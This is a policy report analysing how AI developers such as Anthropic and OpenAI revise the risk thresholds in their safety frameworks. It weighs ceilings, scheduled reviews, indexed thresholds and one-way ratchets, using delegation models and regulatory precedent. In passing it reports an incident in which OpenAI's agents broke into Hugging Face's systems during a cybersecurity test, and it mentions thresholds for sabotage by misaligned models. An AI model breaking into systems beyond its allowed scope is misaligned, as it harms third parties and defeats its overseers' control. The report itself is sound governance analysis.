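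Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy forces the documents to be good. He expects outsiders to compare what different companies publish and put pressure on those that do badly. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, since this revision took a year of effort. He wants revising the policy to be somewhat difficult, though less difficult than he found it.

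One part of the rewrite shows how hard it can be to judge a change on its merits. The old policy had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and Anthropic then had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. The company admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had reached this threshold. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 removed it and kept only the higher one, which was based on a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

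Before version 3.0, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model was below the lower threshold. Version 3.0 then required regular reports on all the company's public models and added a threshold for sabotage. The timing fits the rationalization objection, but the company may have replaced an ambiguous trigger with a better routine.

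Readers can't tell whether the change was an improvement unless they know how dangerous models between the two thresholds are. Nobody can establish this in the grey zone, so the evidence shows neither that the risk is high nor that a looser threshold is safe. Without a presumption against loosening, the company decides by its own judgment.

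## The case for fixing the revision rule

A company can be right that its threshold is out of date and still replace it with one that is too loose. The third position therefore holds that the company should be able to change the value, since it may be wrong, but that a rule should limit how it changes, since the company gains from loosening it.

In the earlier example of the three-month delay, the company would have to keep its promise under a fixed value even if research had shown that the danger was small. If it could revise the threshold freely, it could drop the promise without having learned anything new. A revision rule might let the company change the threshold by a limited amount on its own, at a review whose date it did not choose, and require someone else's consent for any larger change.

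### Proposals for revision rules

Regulators of older technologies have tried something similar. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, surveyed American environmental, health and safety programmes to see how often existing rules change as knowledge improves. They found five that try to adapt routinely, in fields including air pollution, aircraft safety and drug safety. They use the term "planned adaptation" for this practice of revising rules when relevant new knowledge appears and also taking steps to produce that knowledge.

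The International Risk Governance Council took up the idea in *A short introduction to Planned Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), which quotes the survey. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* summarises a 2016 conference where participants also discussed how regulated companies can cope with changing rules. Fixing the revision rule helps because companies then know when and how far a threshold can move, and can plan for it.

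Planned adaptation mainly answers the objection that thresholds become outdated. It does less to address conflicts of interest. The company that revises an AI threshold usually sells the model, unlike an agency that revises a safety rule for aircraft it doesn't sell.

One reason to leave the threshold's value open is that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) concludes that any legal duty for developers to have a scaling policy should probably be rather abstract for now, because outsiders find it hard to write detailed requirements.

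Proposals for AI have mostly dealt with one or two parts of a revision rule. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports a complaint that developers' safety frameworks have no clear mechanism for regular updates. Pistillo proposes that developers write a safety case at set points, at a minimum before further development, internal use and release of a model. A developer that could not make a persuasive case that the risk was low enough would have to strengthen the safeguards in its framework. This would settle the timing of reviews and, if a safety case fails, the direction of the revision.

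In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose minimum standards for all companies and a shared procedure for measuring models against them. Each company could set stricter thresholds, but not looser ones. They had difficulty deciding where to set the minimum. For cyberattacks, they multiply the expected number of attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm from each successful attack, but most of the values they use are illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a number.

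*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a clause from one developer's framework that comes close to a rule for loosening a threshold. Under the clause, the developer may raise its threshold if public evidence emerges that more capable models can spread freely without a significant risk of catastrophe. The developer's own board must approve the change, with input from outside security and AI safety advisers.

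California's SB 53 gives a large developer thirty days to publish a materially modified framework with a justification. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and to explain each update in a changelog (both summarised in Zhu, 2026). In *Silent Revision*, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that a company can meet these duties with a general explanation that leaves out individual changes. He would require developers to list every material change to a commitment and state its direction.

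One proposal limits tightening rather than loosening. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips that would enforce rules about their own use, and suggests "rules about future rules". One is a ratchet that lets the rules on the chips become more permissive but never stricter, because whoever writes them might abuse the power to restrict other people's chips. The ratchet and a limit on loosening both restrict revisions in the direction in which the people making them are likely to go too far.

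### Delegating to a biased expert

Economists have studied how much freedom to give an expert who knows more than you do but wants something different. They call this the delegation problem, and Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Bengt Holmström with introducing it in 1977. The party that wants a good decision is the principal, and the expert is the agent. For example, if a chief executive (the principal) makes every decision herself, she wastes what her manager (the agent) knows, but if she lets him decide freely, he will favour his own interests.

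In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek model a principal who commits in advance to a set of permitted decisions and lets an agent choose among them. The principal can't promise payments that depend on the choice, so she can influence it only by restricting the options. When the principal and agent want sufficiently similar things, the best set is an unbroken range. The paper applies these results to regulating a monopolist with private information, whose position resembles an AI developer's.

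For thresholds, the permitted set is the set of values a developer may choose by itself. It contains one value if the threshold is fixed and every value if the developer can revise the threshold freely. A revision rule can permit more than one value without permitting all of them.

### A worked example

The arithmetic below is this report's own and uses the simplest version of the model. The threshold is a number, and higher numbers are looser. Let θ (theta) be the threshold that is best for society. When society writes the rule, nobody knows θ, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Later, only the developer learns θ.

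The developer wants a threshold of θ + b, where b is its bias toward loosening. Society's loss is the square of the distance between the actual threshold and θ. Doubling the error therefore quadruples the loss, and a threshold that is too strict causes the same loss as one that is too loose by the same amount.

The best fixed value is 0.5, the average of θ. θ's average squared distance from 0.5 is 1/12, or about 0.083, whatever the developer's bias. With free revision, the threshold is always too loose by b, so the loss is b², which is 0.040 when b is 0.2 and 0.160 when b is 0.4.

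Now suppose the developer may choose any threshold up to a ceiling, c. It chooses θ + b if that is below c, and c otherwise. Moving the ceiling slightly matters only when it constrains the developer, and the threshold in those cases is always c. With squared losses, the best single threshold for a group of cases is the average of θ among them. The ceiling constrains the developer when θ is between c − b and 1, so the average is (c − b + 1)/2. Setting this equal to c gives the best ceiling, c = 1 − b.

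When b is 0.2, the best ceiling is therefore 0.8. In 60% of cases θ is below 0.6, the ceiling makes no difference, and the loss is 0.04. In the other 40%, θ lies between 0.6 and 1 and the threshold is 0.8, which gives an average loss of about 0.013. The overall loss is 0.029. For any bias b up to 0.5, the overall loss is b² − 4b³/3. According to Ball and Gao, Holmström proved that an unbroken range is the best set of options to permit under these assumptions.

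A one-way rule that starts at 0.5 lets the developer choose any value up to 0.5, so it works like a ceiling of 0.5. For a bias b up to 0.5, the rule's loss is b²(0.5 − b) + (0.125 + b³)/3.

| Society's expected loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value fixed at 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Free revision | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Free revision up to the best ceiling (1 − b) | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
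| One-way rule starting at 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.056 | 0.079 | 0.083 |

When b reaches 0.5, the best ceiling is also 0.5. The developer wants a threshold of 0.5 even if θ is 0, so it always chooses the ceiling. With a larger bias, it still always chooses the ceiling, and the best ceiling is still 0.5, the average of all possible values of θ. The best rule for a bias of 0.5 or more is therefore a fixed value. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives the same cut-off for a developer's freedom over a single decision.

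### When a revision rule helps

A revision rule helps most at a moderate bias of about 0.29, where fixing the value and allowing free revision are equally bad. There the best ceiling reduces the loss by 38%, from 0.083 to 0.051. With a bias of 0.1, society can almost trust the developer, and the best ceiling reduces the loss by only 13% compared with free revision. Near 0.5, the ceiling does little better than a fixed value.

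A one-way rule can do worse than free revision. With a bias of 0.2, its loss is 0.056, compared with 0.040 for free revision, because it often prevents loosening that would have been good for society. The two do equally well at a bias of 0.25, and the one-way rule does better above that. Its performance depends heavily on the starting value. A one-way rule that started at 0.8 would be identical to the best ceiling for a bias of 0.2. Even from 0.5, it does at least as well as a fixed value of 0.5, because a developer with a bias toward loosening will tighten only when society would want an even tighter threshold.

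To set the ceiling, someone has to estimate the developer's bias, and a poor estimate can cancel the benefit. Suppose a regulator thinks the bias is 0.4 and sets the ceiling at 0.6, but the bias is really 0.2. The loss is 0.040, no better than with free revision. If the regulator instead underestimates the bias and sets the ceiling at 0.8 for a developer with a bias of 0.4, the loss is 0.088, slightly worse than with a fixed value.

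The evidence suggests that developers tend to loosen their commitments when they revise them, but it doesn't establish how strong that tendency is. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments in the frameworks of seven developers. He classed 230 of them, or 75%, as weakening a commitment, removing it, or moving it to a companion document or a non-binding section. Some of these changes may have corrected commitments that were too strict, and the count excludes 173 new commitments. Language models did much of the classification, and no other person classified the changes independently.

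Developers may find a ceiling easier to accept than a fixed value. If the developer's loss is the squared distance between the actual threshold and the one it wants, then with a bias of 0.2 the best ceiling reduces that loss from 0.123 to 0.021. Both sides gain because a ceiling makes use of information that a fixed value ignores. However, Melumad and Shibano (1991) showed in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* that in some versions of the problem, when the two sides disagree enough, communication can benefit the decision maker and harm the informed party.

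Having several thresholds can help even when the bias is large. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* considers two decisions with the same bias. When that bias is 0.5 or more, the best rule is a joint limit, so a developer at the limit could loosen one threshold only by tightening the other. The developer would still like both to be looser, but it has no reason to misrepresent which should be looser. In the example above, limiting the sum of two thresholds to 1 would halve the average loss on each, from 0.083 to 0.042.

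Such a trade would be hard to arrange because thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks have no common scale. Expected harm, which Anterola and colleagues use for both, could serve as that scale if the estimates were better. A developer might also tighten a threshold that none of its models is close to reaching, in exchange for loosening one that is about to delay a release.

### Combining the four parts

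The model covers only how far a threshold may move. None of the works above combines such a limit with rules on timing, approval and publication, but a rule covering all four could draw on several of those works.

Under such a rule, the developer would review each threshold on dates set in advance and after certain events. It could tighten a threshold at any time. It could loosen one on its own only at a review, and only up to a published ceiling. Beyond the ceiling, it would need the consent of a body it does not control. It would list every change with the old and new wording, whether the change tightened or loosened the threshold, and the reason.

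The parts of a revision rule depend on one another. A timetable alone would only set when a company could loosen its thresholds. A ceiling on changes is easy to apply to a number but hard to apply to a threshold written in words. Someone outside the company would need a complete list of the changes to judge whether the new wording went too far.

If this rule had applied in spring 2025, Anthropic could have narrowed its security standard only if a review was due and the change stayed within the ceiling, or if an outside body agreed. The rule would have affected that change only if it covered safeguards as well as thresholds. OpenAI would have needed outside consent to drop its persuasion threshold, since abolishing a threshold is the most extreme way to loosen it, but it could have strengthened its biological and chemical thresholds immediately.

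### What the model leaves out

In the model, the threshold determines when safeguards apply. In practice, a developer that cannot loosen its threshold any further can still underestimate its AI system's capabilities, just as it could under a fixed value. If it underestimates them by 0.1, a ceiling of 0.8 works like a ceiling of 0.9.

Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds create a similar problem by giving companies more reason to produce low risk estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to involve more outside assessors. Companies could also divide a risk into steps and have different people estimate each one, so that nobody produces the final figure alone. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a weapon and another how much it helps with releasing it.

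In Karnofsky's grey zone, the developer does not know θ either. Ball and Gao study an agent who has to pay for information. A very restrictive rule discourages him from looking for it, because he can't act on what he learns. If his bias is small enough, the best rule has a ceiling and also forbids the decisions closest to the one he would choose without research. A comparable rule for thresholds might stop a developer from keeping its preferred value unless it had done the necessary tests. Planned adaptation is also meant to produce knowledge as well as respond to it.

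The model also treats the developer's bias as constant, although a developer has more reason to loosen its threshold when a rival is about to release a similar model. *Random Cap* (2026), another analysis of delegation, makes the same assumption and warns that without it, a single upper limit may not be the best rule. According to Ball and Gao, Melumad and Shibano found that if the bias changes enough with θ, the best rule allows only two values.

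Competitors can also make one another's bias worse. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker thresholds, others come under pressure to match them, which is one of their reasons for wanting a common minimum. Koessler and colleagues see a related danger in measuring a model's risk against what rivals are likely to release, because each company could then justify recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expects from others. Rivals may even change θ itself, because if Anthropic is right that the world would be no safer if it paused alone, the best threshold for one company depends on what the others do.

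When the model is applied to AI, its most doubtful assumption is that the developer cannot change the rule. In *Optimal delegation*, the principal commits to a set of permitted decisions and the agent has to choose among them. But Anthropic and OpenAI write their own revision rules and can amend them. A developer that can raise its ceiling whenever it wants a higher value can in effect revise freely. In the example with a bias of 0.4, free revision would raise society's loss from 0.075 to 0.160, nearly twice the loss from a fixed value.

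## Scheduled reviews, triggers and indexed thresholds

A ceiling limits how far a developer can loosen a threshold, but it does not ensure that anyone reviews the threshold again. A revision rule can do that by setting a review date or naming an event that triggers a review. It can also replace the fixed value with a formula, so that the threshold changes without a new decision.

Scheduled reviews and triggers only require someone to reconsider a threshold. The reviewer may leave the value unchanged, and will often be right to do so. An indexed threshold changes whenever the inputs to its formula change, even when the old value was better.

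### Reviews by date

Article 112 of the EU AI Act provides for reviews of the law, and Article 51(3) allows its compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to be amended. Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the EU's AI Office can raise or lower the threshold. The threshold has not changed so far.

Meanwhile, the number of models above the threshold has grown quickly. By the counts that Kumar and Manning use, it rose from four at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later and about 30 by April 2025, before the Act's duties for the companies behind such models began to apply in August. The threshold no longer singles out a handful of models close to the largest in the world, as it did in 2023. The growth doesn't prove that the threshold is too low, because if a model of that size is dangerous, the law should cover thirty of them as readily as four.

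California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. The state also receives annual advice on whether the law's definitions need updating, but someone must act on that advice before a definition changes. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, so neither duty has yet had a full year to change anything.

OpenAI promises to assess each year whether its *Frontier Governance Framework* is adequate. The assessment need not lead to a change, and the framework does not require the company to review each threshold individually.

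Many of the reviews that companies schedule take the thresholds as given. Every six months OpenAI decides whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if, for example, a model's capabilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month. About once a year Anthropic commissions an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. A company could complete both reviews on time for years without asking whether a threshold was in the right place.

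Older regulation offers some precedent. In 2010, McCray, Oye and Petersen identified five American programmes as routinely adapting their rules. One covers air pollution, where national standards come up for review every five years. Identifying programmes that try to adapt doesn't show that their reviews produced better rules, and a five-year interval would be too long for AI. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the compute behind frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow 1,000- to 3,100-fold between five-yearly reviews, but only four- to fivefold between annual ones, which a regulator could plausibly keep up with.

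### The cost of frequent reviews

Anthropic has tried a much shorter interval of three months, though for testing its models rather than reviewing its thresholds. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training, or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The company said the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods.

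The change moved no threshold, but it meant a model could remain past one for longer before anyone noticed. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by about 40% in three months and doubles in six. A critic could also object that Anthropic relaxed the interval after missing a deadline, though it missed by only three days and the reason it gave is plausible. Staff who must produce a review every quarter have little time to ask whether they are measuring the right thing, and the same would be true of people who had to reconsider every threshold each quarter.

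The compute condition limits the risk from a longer interval. As an example of ordinary progress, Anthropic's current policy describes a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress were twice as fast, which the policy illustrates as 81-fold growth in a year, a fourfold increase would take less than four months, and the tests would happen sooner without an amendment to the policy. A rule for reviewing thresholds could combine a date with an event in the same way.

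### Reviews set off by an event

Anthropic promised in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (March 2025) to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of required safeguards. This replaced an earlier promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current level. The company dropped the earlier promise because thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels.

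A safeguard upgrade is a sensible time for a review. The company has just learned a lot about what its models can do and how hard they are to protect, and outsiders know the upgrade has happened because the company announces it. Once the new safeguards are running, the threshold that required them no longer delays anything, but there is still pressure to loosen thresholds because staff remember how demanding the upgrade was and can see the next threshold ahead.

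Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, which met the condition for the review it had promised less than two months earlier. The policy's changelog then has no entry until version 3.0 in February 2026, so every threshold stayed the same for nine months. Anthropic may have reconsidered all of them and found nothing to change, but readers can't tell because the changelog records amendments, not reviews. Requiring a company to publish the result of each triggered review, including a decision to change nothing, would remove that doubt.

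Version 3.0 also made the trigger harder to apply. Anthropic stopped listing in advance the safeguards that more capable models would need, and kept its safety levels only as names for its current protections. It is therefore no longer clear what counts as "upgrading to a new set of required safeguards". Under version 3.4, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes policy changes "as needed".

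Yet Anthropic has revised its thresholds more often since then. It reworded its automated research threshold in April and July 2026 because discussion had exposed problems with the wording. In May, it reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the threat it was worried about. This is good evidence for those who would let developers revise freely, since no set date or event required these changes.

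The attention was uneven, though. The changelog lists no substantive change over those months to the threshold for less advanced weapons or to the one for sabotage by misaligned models. Both may be fine as they are, but people inside a company will tend to revisit the threshold that is causing arguments, often the one a model is about to reach. A duty to review every threshold would also cover one that had become too loose without anyone objecting. Anthropic says in its policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, but the policy sets no date for deciding.

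### Astra and the framework that was to follow

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced a test of how quickly a framework can respond to events. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that on 7 August the company announced it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion only the night before, after a few days of test results.

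In response, OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release.

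Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described much broader changes. The company was also responding to an incident during a cybersecurity test, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

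In the same statement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its *Preparedness Framework* to bring the new safeguards together and better reflect future models, but it gave no date. On 28 August the company restarted the large training run. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release under the existing framework. It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

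On 18 November, exactly three months after the promise, OpenAI published an account of its risk management. It describes new practice but is not a new edition of the framework. In early December, the April 2025 version was still the latest that could be found.

The episode counts against the simplest form of the rationalization objection. A threshold was about to delay a flagship model, and OpenAI neither loosened it nor argued that Astra had not reached it. The company accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. But it was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and it judged for itself when the safeguards were sufficient, so it might have acted differently under less scrutiny.

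The obsolescence objection applied much more to the tests than to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI could still apply its April 2025 description of Critical capability, but Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that some of those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 and also had experts assess the model.

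A yearly review would have been of little use for Astra. It was released only 27 days after the announcement that it might be at the Critical level, and a review date fixed in advance would have had about a 7% chance of falling in that period. For a review to matter in such a case, an event has to trigger it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions changes in model capabilities and incidents in the industry as reasons to assess the framework, but these are only factors for the legal department to consider, and neither automatically requires an assessment.

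OpenAI was right to improve its safeguards without waiting for a revised document, and the combined rule described earlier would let a developer tighten at any time. Since August, OpenAI has required its new monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had classed Sol as High, but the *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards during development to the higher Critical level. The company has in effect set a tighter threshold in a blog post. If it later raised that threshold, it would have no framework text to amend, so the rules that govern amendments would not apply. A deadline for writing emergency measures into the framework, say 60 days, would close this gap without slowing the emergency response.

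Astra's classification may also have triggered a duty to revise under the EU's Code of Practice, which requires at least one capability tier that a model has not yet reached. In the published version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the top tier for cyberattacks, Tier 3, describes almost exactly the same abilities as the Critical threshold, so if Astra meets one, it presumably meets the other. OpenAI may have added a higher tier to the full framework it keeps for EU purposes, of which the public document is only a summary. Either way, the Code's requirement is a well-designed trigger, because it takes effect exactly when a developer has run out of thresholds.

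### A line that moves with the largest model

An indexed threshold needs no review to stay current. Kumar and Manning examine one for compute, which they call "frontier-connected". A regulator would identify the largest existing model at the start of, say, a three-month period. Any model trained during that period with at least a tenth of that model's compute would be subject to extra reporting. The threshold would rise as the largest models grew.

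To compare this with a fixed threshold, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models companies will release at each size. They assume that the computing power available for AI grows about fourfold a year and that 30% to 40% of it goes into training models for release. They divide that share among large and small models in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took around 90% of the total. They run the forecast 1,000 times with different assumptions.

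They report running totals for a fixed line but only each year's new models for a relative line. The table converts the running totals to approximate yearly counts by subtracting each median total from the next. The last column shows where the relative line would stand if the largest training run grew fourfold a year from 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, their figure for 2024's largest model.

| Year | New models above 10<sup>25</sup> | New models above 10<sup>26</sup> | New models within a factor of ten of the largest | Relative line, in operations |
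|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 6.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 | 9.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

By 2028 the EU's fixed threshold would cover about three times as many new models a year as the relative one. In total, Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of that year, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. The true number could be higher, because their data include only notable models. It would also differ from the number the EU regulates, since some models never reach the European market and some companies may have obligations for modifying other companies' models.

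The relative count stays steady largely because of how the forecast works. If total computing power doubles and the largest model takes the same share of it as before, every size category doubles too, and the number of models in each stays the same. The count does change with the largest model's share. In Kumar and Manning's example, about 56 models fall within a factor of ten of the largest when that model takes 5% of the year's training compute, and about five when it takes 50%. A relative threshold would therefore cover fewer companies in a more concentrated industry, however fast the models grew.

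The past counts also varied more than the forecast ones. From 2020 to 2023, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7, 19, 16 and 11. The estimate for 2024 rises to 31 because that year's largest model was slightly smaller than the largest of 2023. When the largest models stop growing, others catch up, and a relative threshold covers more of them.

### How a relative line can let risk rise

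A stable number of models is attractive for a regulator with a fixed staff. But Kumar and Manning say that whether a relative threshold is better depends partly on whether a model's danger comes from the absolute amount of compute behind it or from how close it is to the frontier.

Suppose a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations can help an amateur make a biological weapon. On the figures in the table, the relative threshold covers a new model of that size in 2026 but exempts one in 2027, though the later model is at least as dangerous and more companies can afford to train it. By 2028 the threshold is nearly 100 times the EU's present figure. The most capable exempt model therefore improves every year, because it can be larger and because better algorithms achieve more with each operation.

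Some dangers depend on how a model compares with others. The largest models are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has studied, and people defending computer networks can use this year's best model against attackers who have last year's. A relative threshold makes sense for these dangers, but much less for a weapon against which defences improve slowly, because a stronger model elsewhere does not protect the victims.

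A threshold set relative to the largest model loosens automatically whenever someone trains a larger one. Nobody has to argue for the change, which removes the opportunity to rationalize it but also the need to justify it. Developers collectively determine how fast the threshold rises by the size of the models they build. The regulator also needs to know the size of the largest model, and the figures that Kumar and Manning rely on are mostly outside estimates.

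Indexing also requires someone to choose a fraction. If the threshold were about a third of the largest run instead of a tenth, the forecast would be six to eight new models a year. At about a thirtieth, it would be 20 to 24. If a regulator picked a tenth to keep its workload manageable, the threshold would have no particular connection to danger.

A rule could limit the growth in risk by combining the two kinds of threshold and applying whichever was lower. With a fixed cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the relative threshold would apply until sometime in 2027, and the cap from then on. The regulator's workload would then start growing again, reaching about 34 new models in 2028, compared with 48 under the EU's present figure. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could cope with such growth by hiring more staff and imposing lighter duties on less risky models. Because the cap would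 be a fixed value, the rule would still need a date or an event to trigger a review of it.

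## Thresholds that may only be tightened

A developer can use even a well-timed review to loosen a threshold that is about to delay its model. A one-way rule, or ratchet, prevents this by letting the developer tighten the threshold but never loosen it.

A one-way rule is appealing largely because nobody has to judge motives. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, outsiders could not tell whether the company thought the standard was mistaken or merely found it inconvenient. A one-way rule would have barred the change in either case. It would still have let the company tighten the standard in response to a new danger, which a fixed value would not.

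### One-way promises in AI frameworks

Anthropic has adopted weak versions of this rule for its safeguards and goals, but not for its thresholds. For models that cross its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time", though the specific measures may change. The company can still rewrite the threshold so that fewer models cross it, and its board can amend the promise.

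The promise is also unclear about how high the minimum is. One of the measures is a set of classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This could mean that the initial version is the minimum, so Anthropic could build much better classifiers and later go back to the original strength. It could also mean that the company must match whatever it currently uses, which would make every improvement permanent.

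Anthropic makes a looser promise about the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports. It will keep them as described or report noteworthy changes, and it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. It can therefore weaken one safeguard if another makes up for it, or weaken one temporarily.

Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a Roadmap goal simply because it cannot meet the goal. This commits the company only to making an effort, and it rules out only one reason for lowering a goal. Anthropic may still lower a goal because it has found a better use of its staff's time, and a team that is about to miss a goal can often find such a reason. Outsiders would again have to judge motives, but they can at least see what changed, because Anthropic must discuss changes to the Roadmap in its Risk Reports.

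### The American rule for appliances

Since 1987, US law has allowed efficiency standards for household appliances to be tightened but not loosened. The Department of Energy sets these standards for products such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1) forbids it to amend one in a way that raises a product's maximum allowed energy use or lowers its minimum required efficiency.

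Congress had some reason to distrust DOE. Congress had ordered binding standards in 1978, but by 1983 DOE had decided that none of the nine priority products should have one. A federal court found that decision unsupported. Environmentalists and manufacturers then negotiated a compromise, which Congress passed with the one-way clause in it.

The main court test of the clause was *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), decided by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. On 22 January 2001, two days after a new president took office, DOE published a standard for central air conditioners that the previous administration had prepared. The standard raised the minimum efficiency from about 10 to 13 on a scale of cooling per unit of electricity. Manufacturers had until 2006 to comply.

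Eleven days later, after a White House request to delay pending rules, DOE postponed the new standard's effective date. It then suspended the standard indefinitely, and in May 2002 it lowered the required rating from 13 to 12. For the same amount of cooling, a unit rated 13 uses 23% less electricity than one rated 10, and a unit rated 12 uses 17% less.

DOE argued that the clause did not yet protect the higher standard. Under a definition DOE had written, protection began only after a date DOE chose or after DOE finished reconsidering the standard, whichever came later. The court rejected this because DOE could have delayed the limit on its own power forever by repeatedly reconsidering the standard. The court held that the clause applied as soon as DOE published a standard, even if manufacturers had years to comply.

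When a one-way rule takes effect matters for AI because developers often publish safeguards before any model needs them. A rule that applied from publication would have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. The company's current promise to maintain its measures would not have prevented the change, because Anthropic had not yet put ASL-3 into use.

### Attempts to loosen the standards since 2025

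In May 2025 DOE announced plans to eliminate or reduce 47 regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026), 24 of these planned actions concerned efficiency standards. DOE now argues that the clause protects only the levels Congress wrote into the law, so the department may undo anything it added later. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) objects that this would let lighting requirements return to where they were decades ago. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) also finds the argument hard to reconcile with the 2004 decision. Anthropic's promise about its classifiers is open to the same dispute over whether the minimum stays at its original level or rises with each improvement.

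DOE has made little progress with these plans. By September 2026 it had completed none of its 17 proposed rescissions of product standards, according to an advocate of stricter standards quoted in The Western Journal's *Biden's DOE Set Invasive Rules Over Your Stove, Furnace, and Washer*. In November, *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026) still described DOE as considering the cutbacks. However, DOE has deregulated two categories of product, arguing that the clause does not apply to products that Congress did not itself bring under the law.

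Congress and the courts can still remove a standard. In 2025 Congress revoked three recent tightenings of the standards for some gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators. In August 2026 a federal appeals court struck down a 2024 standard for stoves and ovens because DOE had bypassed the usual public comment procedures, as KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens* reports.

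DOE also controls how strictly it enforces the standards. Mondaq's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover And Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* describes 14 months with little public evidence of enforcement before the department sued an air-conditioner company in March 2026. A one-way rule can keep a standard legally in force while the regulator does little to enforce it.

### When loosening corrects a mistake

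A one-way rule also prevents some improvements. Anthropic's demotion of its autonomous replication threshold to a checkpoint in October 2024 may have been one. The old threshold had required ASL-3 safeguards for models with early signs of this ability. The company said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but no longer thought that abilities at the level it had chosen called for ASL-3. Under a one-way rule, it would have had to keep the threshold.

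A commenter on Anthropic's announcement objected that the company had replaced the old trigger with a riskier one, the ability to do AI research, without explaining why. The changelog gives Anthropic's conclusion but no evidence for it, so outsiders can't check whether the change corrected a mistake.

Keeping the old threshold might have delayed a new model. All of Anthropic's models were then running under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, so Anthropic would have had to hold back any new model that crossed the threshold until ASL-3 was ready. But Anthropic applied ASL-3 to its leading model in May 2025 anyway, so the old threshold could have affected its leading models for only about seven months.

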